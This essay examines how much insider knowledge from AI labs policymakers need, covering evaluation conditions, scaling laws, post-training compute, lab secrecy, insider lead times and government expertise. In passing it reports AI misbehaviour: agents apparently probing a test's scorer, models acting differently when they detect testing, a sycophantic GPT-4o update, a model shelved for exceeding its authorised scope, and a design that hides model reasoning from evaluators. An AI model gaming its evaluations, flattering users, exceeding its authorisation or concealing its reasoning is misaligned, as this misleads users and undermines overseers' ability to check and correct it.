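Policymakers see more of evaluation than of training because companies publish test scores. Much of evaluators' skill is knowing how strongly each test condition affects the score.

A model's score depends partly on the wording of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, recognised hateful statements after it was given a few worked examples. They scored it from 0 to 1, rewarding both catching hateful statements and avoiding false alarms. The model scored 0.354 when it had to answer yes or no, and 0.672 when it could also answer "neither". A reader who saw only one of these figures would get a very different idea of the model's ability depending on which it was.

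Tools can matter even more. A model that works through a long task needs a harness, the software that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and keeps track of what has happened. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported two results on the same day for OpenAI's new flagship model on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

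The foundation treats the lower figure as the one for comparing models, which is sensible because every model faced the same conditions. The higher figure better indicates what a user with OpenAI's software can get the model to do. An official who wants to know whether a model could help with a dangerous task should care more about this kind of figure.

The number of attempts has an effect that anyone can calculate. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

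1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

So an evaluator could truthfully report either 30% or 83%. The 83% figure is relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success, while the 30% figure is more relevant to a company that wants to leave the model unattended.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR concluded in its report on the Hugging Face break-in that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. When a model is studying the scorer, its score is a poor measure of the ability being tested. A model may also recognise a test of its conduct and behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning if the lab lets them see it.

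Labs also have the advantage of knowing what was in their models' training data. OpenAI staff said in the GPT-4.5 recording that they preferred to test how well the model predicted the company's internal code, which they knew was not on the internet, so that memorised material would not inflate the results. An outside body can write its own private questions, and government testers have good reason to do so. But it can't check whether similar material was in the training data unless the lab shows it the data.

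People sometimes notice problems that test scores don't show. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found the company's first explanation thin but welcomed a second, which described in detail how OpenAI makes and tests updates. According to that account, the automated tests and a trial with users had gone well, but some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' unease was craft in the strict sense, since they could not say exactly what was wrong. How much weight a lab gives to such unease is organisational knowledge, and outsiders could learn about it in this case only because the company chose to disclose it.

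People who have never worked at a lab can learn much of this skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, an outside body, produced both of GPT-6 Astra's scores itself. Anyone with time and a budget can vary prompts, tools and attempts, and a government institute that tests models from several companies may learn things that staff at any one of them don't. Lack of access tends to hold outsiders back. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on a reading test through OpenAI's public service, and they suspected that OpenAI had run the test differently. GPT-3 also did worse than their own model at recognising hateful statements, and they speculated that the service might have added safety controls to the original model. They could have checked both guesses with access to the bare model and to OpenAI's test set-up, but not with experience at another lab.

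### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Altman recalls, in a transcript from StationLM, that when OpenAI discovered these laws it seemed to have stumbled on "one giant secret". OpenAI researchers published them in 2020. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, published a widely used version:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

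L is the loss on text that the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot reduce. The other constants (A, B, α and β) come from fitting the curve to the results of many small training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow.

Both exponents are around 0.35 in one later fit. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a lab with ten times the compute can make the model and the data each about 3.2 times larger. Each term then falls by a factor of 3.2^0.35, or about 1.5, which removes about a third of the error above the floor. A hundred times the compute removes a little over half. Progress from scale alone is therefore expensive, but predictable enough for companies to plan around.

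The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. Meta had deliberately copied GPT-3's size, and it repeated the mistake by scheduling 300 billion tokens for 175 billion parameters. Under the 20-token rule, the same compute, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

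Published constants can also be wrong. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from the charts in their paper and found that the constants in the formula did not fit the data. The 20-token advice still held, because other methods in the paper supported it, but anyone who had used the constants to plan a run would have been misled. A lab can fit the curve to its own small runs, which use its own data and architecture, and refit it whenever either changes. OpenAI's staff described refining their method for this from one project to the next.

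An internal fit helps a lab choose the size of a model. Staff also use it to predict the loss at each stage of training, so they can notice when a run is behind. Hugging Face used an older model's results for the same purpose, and without them it might have finished training a model with half the parameters badly initialised. Labs can also estimate how good a model will be before they build it.

Even so, these fits don't account for what a model is for, and they predict its loss, not its abilities. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, far above the published optimum, because it wanted a small model for ordinary devices and had its chips for a fixed period. The GPT-4.5 team could forecast loss, but they said on the recording that the finished model had nuanced abilities that "were not in anyone's bingo card". An official with a lab's best scaling curve could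 not tell from it whether the next model could write a working computer virus.

### From pretraining to post-training

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's accompanying technical paper said it "is not a frontier model", and that the company deleted the line within hours without explanation. tmychow notes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that OpenAI's own launch video showed it doing worse than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. GPT-4.5 answered straight away, while models such as o1 and o3-mini first reason at length. OpenAI's research chief told Big Technology that the two approaches have different trade-offs, with GPT-4.5 better at tasks like creative writing.

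The reasoning models came from a change in post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that labs typically used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training until around September 2024, when researchers found ways to make much larger amounts of post-training useful. Tripling post-training compute then improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less because post-training had been such a small part of the total.

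Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough figures for GPT-4.5: $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. It estimates that with the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would have matched GPT-4.5's performance. The tenfold reduction in pretraining spending is approximate, rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, more data and more time than it had under pressure from competitors. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the figures. The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably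 used more compute overall once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

A law that sets its threshold in operations could treat two equally capable models differently. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^26 operations of pretraining and 1% of that in post-training, which would put it above the American states' threshold of 10^26. If Epoch AI's rough tenfold saving applies, a lab could later match it with 2 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and the same amount of post-training, or 2.2 × 10^25 in all. That model would be far below the states' threshold, though still above the EU's.

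Outsiders also now find it harder to estimate total training compute. The formula of six operations per parameter per token works for pretraining because the developer goes through the data a known number of times. In reinforcement learning, compute depends on how many attempts the model makes at each task, how long the attempts are and how many the developer discards. Labs rarely publish any of this. Distillation makes the total harder to define, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

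Epoch AI expected the disparity to be temporary. It cites an estimate that labs could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it within eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and that training runs would resume growing. Compute would then become a better guide to capability again. But to tell whether that has happened, an official would need to know how a lab divides its compute between pretraining and post-training. That information is private, though a law could require labs to report it.

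### How many secrets labs hold

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed models by months, not years. Some people conclude that labs hold few important secrets, because companies without the methods behind the best models should fall further and further behind if those methods were both valuable and well hidden. The public record partly supports this view. Developers build openly on one another's designs. Hugging Face notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture and that the first Qwen models started from Llama's. Hugging Face's own playbook would have been a lab's trade secret a few years earlier.

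But followers can copy a model's abilities by distillation without learning how its maker produced them. Even Hugging Face's fully documented recipe for SmolLM3 includes question-and-answer data from Qwen and rewritten text generated by other models. The recipe shows how to build SmolLM3 when stronger models already exist, but not how to build the strongest one. If much of the open models' progress comes from distillation, their closeness to the leading models is evidence that abilities spread quickly, but little evidence about whether methods do.

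Benchmark scores alone can't show whether a model learned from a stronger one or its maker discovered the same methods, because the score may be the same in both cases. Better evidence would come from tasks for which there was not yet a strong model to copy, or from an open developer moving ahead of the closed labs. Developers know how much of their training data came from other companies' models, but outsiders generally do not, so both sides are arguing with incomplete information.

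In the GPT-4.5 recording, a staff member comes closest to describing directly what labs are hiding. They expected future progress in data efficiency to come from accumulating small gains, "10% here, 20% there". Ten improvements of 10% each multiply to a factor of 2.6. If a lab's lead is built this way, it has many secrets, none of them decisive. Rivals can rediscover any one of them without catching up, which would explain how a lab can keep its lead while individual methods leak. A single former employee would also know only a few of the improvements, and a government that wanted all of them would have to get them from the company.

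## How far ahead lab staff can see

Insider knowledge is most valuable before other people have it. An insider's lead time is how long she knows something before well-connected outsiders do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thinks insiders' knowledge of safety methods matters most, tried to estimate this lead time in his 2026 post, which his colleague Anders edited heavily.

### The crystal ball

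Buck imagines choosing between a crystal ball and a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The crystal ball would tell him everything he would otherwise learn about AI over the next n months, including rumours, while the job would give him whatever private information employees get. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to him if n were 2.5, counting only information that helps make AI go well. He leaves out the job's other benefits, such as using the newest models for research.

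The figure measures the value of insider knowledge, not the average delay before outsiders learn it. An employee may learn some things about her own company a year early but hear about a competitor's plans no sooner than Buck does. The crystal ball shows only a short way ahead, but it covers every company.

The autumn of 2026 shows how much can happen in 2.5 months. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On that day the ball would have shown Buck everything that became public up to about 17 November. He would have seen OpenAI announce that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematics problem, and then publish hundreds more results. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the releases he would have seen next: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's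 Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. An OpenAI employee could have known on 3 September that the unreleased model existed, but she probably had only gossip about Anthropic's and Google's plans.

Buck says he isn't very sure of his number. It is one researcher's judgement, similar to the median view of the lab staff he has asked, though he doesn't say how many he asked. He would like someone to run a proper survey. The newest model he mentions is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, so he probably made the estimate before that summer's events. He measured the gap from his own position, and an official without friends at the labs would be further behind.

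### Where the lead matters

Buck thinks insiders' advantage matters most in safety practice, less in what models can do, and least in algorithms and architecture (the design of the network).

On safety, employees know how their company trains its current models to behave, which problems keep coming up and what staff do about them. They also know more about how the company prevents misuse. This information has moderately changed how some employees Buck knows view the risk of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, while others say it made little difference.

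One commenter on Buck's post wondered why companies would guard such methods so closely, since they seem less commercially sensitive than methods for making models more capable. Another replied that character training is already fairly open, because OpenAI writes about the specification its models should follow and Anthropic writes about its models' personas. If so, the most important part of the insiders' lead is smaller than Buck thinks. But a specification describes the behaviour a company wants, not what training produced that behaviour or how often it failed.

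Buck ranks algorithms last partly because he thinks labs have few important secrets left, and partly because the secrets they do have seldom matter for safety. In his view, none of the publicly known changes in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, matters for understanding whether a model will behave as intended. He allows some exceptions. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the scaling results that DeepMind published in 2022, which outsiders could have used to predict progress. OpenAI staff learned early that reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning, the method behind o1. He says outsiders now know most of what matters for safety about all of these.

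A commenter had the impression that labs have kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that far more information passes between labs than from labs to open developers. The commenter also wrote that some lab staff work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Employees can therefore see which directions their colleagues take seriously long before there is a result to hide, although many of those directions will fail.

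The commenter could not reconcile these secrets with how closely open models follow the closed ones. Distillation may explain more of this than Buck implies, the open models may be worse than they look, or the secrets may matter little. Buck is clearly right to rank the secrets last only if they matter little.

Later in 2026, a technique inside GPT-6 Astra provided evidence against the ranking. Before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Evaluators rely on a model's written reasoning, so a model that does more of its work internally is harder to check. According to ZURB, a design company that also publishes AI news, Buck said this kind of design, known as "opaque recurrence", was maybe "the single worst development for AI security/safety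 to date". If this second-hand quotation is accurate, he now thinks that at least one architectural choice matters enormously to safety, and OpenAI's engineers must have known about that choice while they were training the model.

### How long labs have kept models to themselves

The time between a model existing inside a lab and the public hearing of it is a more direct measure of how far ahead lab staff can see than anyone's estimate, though it covers only capabilities.

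| Model | Earliest known date inside the lab | What the public got, and when | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | Announcement, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | By November 2023, under the name Q* | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, early version in staff use | Test results, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | By about 1 August 2026, in testing | Release, 3 September 2026 | At least a month |
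| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 1 September 2026 | News of its existence, 8 September 2026 | At least a week |

The lengths of the two long gaps, for GPT-4 and o1, are uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives the August 2022 date, but Willison (2023) quotes OpenAI's statement that it spent six months aligning the model. Staff therefore had a rough version for much of the gap, and it is unclear when they had one they could have sold. Buck, the source for o1's dates, counts from Q*, a project that existed by November 2023, but it is not publicly known how much of o1's ability Q* already had. Insiders still knew something important early in both cases, and for GPT-4 they knew that the model was more intelligent than outsiders would have expected.

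In 2026 the news came out faster. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, and its *System Card* (2026), which reports the test results, is dated 7 April. Buck calls the gap a month, but it is six weeks counting from the early version. Anthropic told the public what the model could do but gave access only to partners working on cyber defence.

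GPT-6 Astra became publicly known through a leak. Around 1 August, The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* relayed a report that the model was already in testing and that Altman had shown it to politicians and regulators in Washington that week. OpenAI says its staff were using Astra weeks before the launch. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some of the training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

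OpenAI already had a better model when it released its new flagship, Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved a question about fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, quotes the company's timeline, in which staff set the model to work after hearing rumours on 1 September and had a result on 5 September. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable" than Astra, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). Astra's first customers therefore believed they were close to the frontier when OpenAI's staff knew of a much more capable model.

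The public heard about this model quickly but could not use it until much later. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026) that Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, about nine weeks after the agents started work, that the model was the next generation of GPT and would be out soon. GPT-6.2 Astra followed two weeks later, but it is unclear whether it is the same model.

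OpenAI had heard about the mathematics itself by 1 September, a week before the public announcement. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been collaborating on related problems and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's early knowledge fits the commenter's view that information flows readily between labs. But Willison attributes it to gossip among mathematicians, so some people outside the labs may have known just as early.

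Some models are never released. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The date when staff first had access to it is not public. The table also omits any models that labs built but never mentioned, so the longest gaps are probably longer than it shows.

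### Whether insiders forecast better

People with early information ought to make better predictions, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of lab staff and outside forecasters answering the same questions. The available evidence is less direct.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, provide some evidence of how far ahead lab staff can see. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired's report from February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed someone for using confidential information on sites such as Polymarket. The company did not disclose the trades. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* says that Unusual Whales, which looks for suspicious trading, had flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events. Ground News describes one cluster, in which 13 new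 accounts bet $309,486, an average of about $24,000 each, in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

If these traders were insiders, they knew a launch date their employer had already set, and betting on it required no judgement about AI. The flagged trades also don't give a success rate, because losing bets would have attracted less suspicion. The trades may still have been useful to outsiders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the markets courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets add a signal. Someone watching the market could have guessed a day or so early that the browser was coming.

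Companies also make predictions that outsiders can check. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to have a system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the intern stage. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI defined the goal, chose how much to spend on it and measured the result, so meeting the date is weak evidence that its staff can predict AI progress better than outsiders. OpenAI will find it harder to claim it has met the 2028 target if the system plainly can't run a research project.

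Insiders have also failed to foresee some of the most important events. OpenAI's staff could use ChatGPT before anyone else, but by Buck's account, the public's response still surprised the people who had worked on it. It surprised Buck too, although he had already talked to similar chatbots. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American labs, whose jobs gave them no private information about it. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals knew about reinforcement learning on written reasoning. If so, its staff didn't know how large their lead was.

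One commenter suggests that inside knowledge can make some things harder to see. Employees who are sure they hold the secrets to an ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies often knew about the start-ups that later overtook them but dismissed them as irrelevant.

The Navier–Stokes work shows how long it can take a lab to understand a result it already has. OpenAI published its proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University showed that the two versions did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. OpenAI's staff had known since 5 September that they had a solution, but outsiders were the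 ones who noticed that the paper described something else.

Lab staff are also a self-selected group of people who understand AI. Someone who expects progress to stall is less likely to take a lab job and more likely to leave one, so a survey of staff would find confidence in rapid progress even if nothing in the labs' private results justified it. This applies to many safety researchers too, who joined because they expected AI to become powerful and dangerous. Colleagues who share these expectations then reinforce them.

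Financial incentives push in a similar direction. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect rapid progress, and lose if evidence of danger leads to a pause or strict regulation. Executives have the same interest and a larger audience. When Altman promised the new model in Abu Dhabi, he also said that AI was already smarter than top scientists most of the time. He may believe it, and he had seen results his audience had not, but he was also advertising a product.

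These biases affect forecasts more than factual reports. Company records could confirm a statement like "The model finished training in August," so a shareholder has little room to slant it. "It will change how science works within two years" depends on what the speaker thinks follows from the model's test scores, and private access to the scores helps only partly. A policymaker who hears both from the same person has good reason to trust the report more than the forecast.

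### Why the lead could grow

Buck expects lab staff's lead to shrink in the short term. Labs that compete closely have to release new models soon after finishing them, and he doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. The releases of November 2026 support his view. The three big American labs launched new flagship models within ten days of each other, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

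He thinks this could reverse if one company got far ahead of the others, perhaps because its AI systems were speeding up its own research. A lab with a one-month lead loses customers if it withholds its best model, but with a one-year lead, its second-best model still beats everything else on sale, so it can keep the best one for its own researchers. It then has more computing power for research, because it isn't using any to serve its strongest model to customers, and rivals can't distil that model. Both effects extend its lead, which further reduces the pressure to release. In such a period, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion, the public could be using models far weaker than the ones shaping the company's decisions.

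In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The company then published 722 manuscripts. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A lab that can get research from an unreleased model with so little computing power has less need to sell the model. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for its ability to accelerate AI development. But OpenAI announced the results within days or weeks, and its rivals were releasing strong models of their own.

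Safety concerns can also lengthen the wait, as they did for Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1. A lab may then announce a model but hold it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or announce a result but withhold the evidence. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the Yang–Mills problem in physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, so outsiders know about the claim but can't judge it.

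Buck argues that releases could also become less informative. Companies earn more from finished applications than from access to a bare model, so they have reason to sell products such as coding agents, which show users little of what the underlying model is doing. Outsiders could then learn less from the newest product than they did from earlier models, even if they had it on the day it was released.

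Regulation and pressure from employees could have the opposite effect, especially after a visible accident. Buck mentions California's quarterly reports on internal use and thinks somewhat stronger rules would give him some of the information he lacks. Those reports go to a state office, so they shorten the government's wait for information more than the public's.

He also warns that a two-month lead would represent more progress if research sped up. If research went twice as fast and the lead time also doubled, insiders would be four times as far ahead in progress as they are now. He expects lab staff to stop sharing gossip in such a period. Public debate might then begin only after a company had made irreversible decisions.

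## Which kind of knowledge policymakers lack

Whether a government could use two or three months' foresight depends on what its own people already know. There is little evidence about what they know, and nearly all of it concerns general technical literacy.

### What officials say they know

Most of the evidence comes from asking officials how well informed they feel. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Of these, 52% said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said adequately informed. More than half thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so many had little reason to study the subject.

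National legislators were no more confident. In May 2023 YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The margin of error for a sample that size is seven or eight points. Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, reports that 6% thought existing regulators had the necessary skills, and Verdict reports that 69% lacked confidence in them.

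Those answers are more than three years old, and many politicians have since started using AI. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). But someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how its maker tested it.

None of these figures comes from a test of knowledge. People who feel ill-informed may know more than people who feel confident, and the MPs were rating their grasp of AI's social effects, not their understanding of how it works. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) assumes that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether an AI technology is safe. This may well be right, but it is not a finding of the paper.

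Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask which aspects of AI, including technical ones, officials know least about, and track their competence over time. Researchers could also test officials' knowledge directly without much difficulty, by giving a few hundred legislative staff the same system card with several planted errors and counting how many each person found. They could add questions whose answers only lab employees would normally know, to measure how much insider knowledge reaches officials informally.

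### Staff and training

Headcounts are more objective than self-assessments, though they don't show what staff know about AI. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980. The in-house expertise of the three agencies that research, audit and cost policy for Congress has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. The number of staff on science-related committees, such as the House science committee, fell by nearly half between 1994 and 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*. One former science staffer described members resorting to Google and Wikipedia, then calling whichever expert they could reach.

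Congress once had its own body for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, set up a technology team to take over that role. The team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing". He doesn't expect such offices to attract people from the cutting edge of AI, but he thinks they can hire people who know far more than the average legislator.

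In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The Belfer Center gathered views from more than 140 people, including former members, staff, scientists and lobbyists, and also found a gap between the scientific and technical resources Congress needs and those it has.

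Engineers were overrepresented in Congress by an older count from IEEE-USA InSight, holding about 4% of the seats while making up about half a percent of the population. Scientific training among state legislators is declining, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures*. Few legislators trained in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who did, has said he often has to explain to colleagues that the main danger isn't evil robots with red lasers for eyes.

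The executive branch doesn't know exactly what expertise it has, either. The GAO found in 2023 that the Defense Department had serious trouble identifying its AI workforce. A 2025 report on staffing for AI emergencies from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, cites this audit. People interviewed for the report said the government has no complete list of the AI security specialists who hold clearances.

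All this suggests that many legislators and officials lack general technical literacy, or the staff to supply it. Most policymakers probably lack insider knowledge too, since an office that can't keep up with published research is unlikely to know what the labs leave unpublished, but this is only an inference.

### The testing bodies

CAISI and UK AISI are different because their job is to test frontier models. CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff when the Institute for Law & AI wrote its report, including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, CAISI receives $10 million a year, has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Collin Burns, who became director in April, served only days, and his successor resigned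 after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. If its expertise serves only the White House, it will do little for Congress, which began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

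UK AISI is much larger. It has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper doesn't give the period the funding covers, but the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. That implies that UK AISI spends around $80 million a year and that the £360 million covers about six years.

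Even so, UK AISI lacks much of what lab staff know. Companies don't tell its researchers how they train their top models, and it has no regulatory power to make them do so. Its staff are skilled at testing models, though, and they learn some private facts before the public does. For example, its testers knew more about Claude Mythos Preview than most outside researchers. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to that model, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

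The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require makers of general-purpose models to hand over information, and can evaluate the models itself. The Office could use these powers to obtain private facts without hiring from labs, provided that someone on its staff knows what to ask for. It employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists, so its total headcount would not show how many people could evaluate a model.

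### Where the experts work

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the great majority of American AI security experts work outside government. It counted as an expert anyone with the technical skill to respond to AI risks that threaten national security. Frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security alone. The institute relied on interviews and public information, and it concedes that any map of outside experts is a best guess, partly because companies are reluctant to describe their staff.

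Some of this expertise is outside the labs, in universities, non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and government-funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND. The institute thinks the research centres are the easiest to draw on quickly, because many of their staff already hold clearances and the centres have contracts with agencies. A government short of testers or security engineers could therefore recruit some without approaching a lab.

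Bringing such people in is slow. Even the fast hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get the clearances that much of the work requires, which excludes many of the best researchers. One route lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits but not from for-profit companies, which rules out the labs. Another lets agencies bring in consultants from industry, but not for work that regular employees already do. Managers often know too little about the technology to tell a strong candidate from a weak one.

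Money is the other obstacle. Top researchers at frontier labs can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries don't go above six. Many also own shares or options that they may have to give up to avoid a conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

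Hiring campaigns have had mixed results. The Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but some have since left.

### What labs know, and what nobody knows

There is stronger evidence that public sources don't supply insider knowledge. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which draws on more than 100 experts, developers often keep private what data they trained on, which safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The leading companies also use more capable systems internally than any the public can try. Outsiders can't fill the gap by building a comparable model, because the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year.

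Companies have some legitimate reasons for this secrecy, such as keeping their models secure, but it also hides information that policymakers need. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can stop a model from learning about biological threats, but an official who can't see the data can't tell whether a lab has filtered it. Bengio and colleagues think that new disclosure laws and better open-weight models may narrow this information gap, though the laws are too recent to judge their effect.

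Governments also lack some knowledge that nobody has. Developers can't always predict how a new model will behave, often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, and can't reliably estimate the chance that it will do something harmful. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a lab relying on those benchmarks would also have missed the problem.

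On the hardest safety questions, a former employee of an AI lab can tell a government which tests the lab tried and what its experts suspected. That is useful, but the government would still need research to get an answer.

### Five tasks

Whether governing frontier AI requires insider knowledge depends on the task. Officials need general technical literacy for all five tasks in the table, but the tasks differ in what else they require and how soon.

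| Task | Insider knowledge it needs most | Time usually available |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a general law | Very little | Months or years |
| Setting a technical threshold | Private facts | Months, with regular revision |
| Judging a lab's safety claim | Private facts, organisational knowledge, sometimes recipes | Weeks |
| Running evaluations | Craft in testing | Days or weeks |
| Responding to an incident | Private facts, organisational knowledge, craft | Hours or days |

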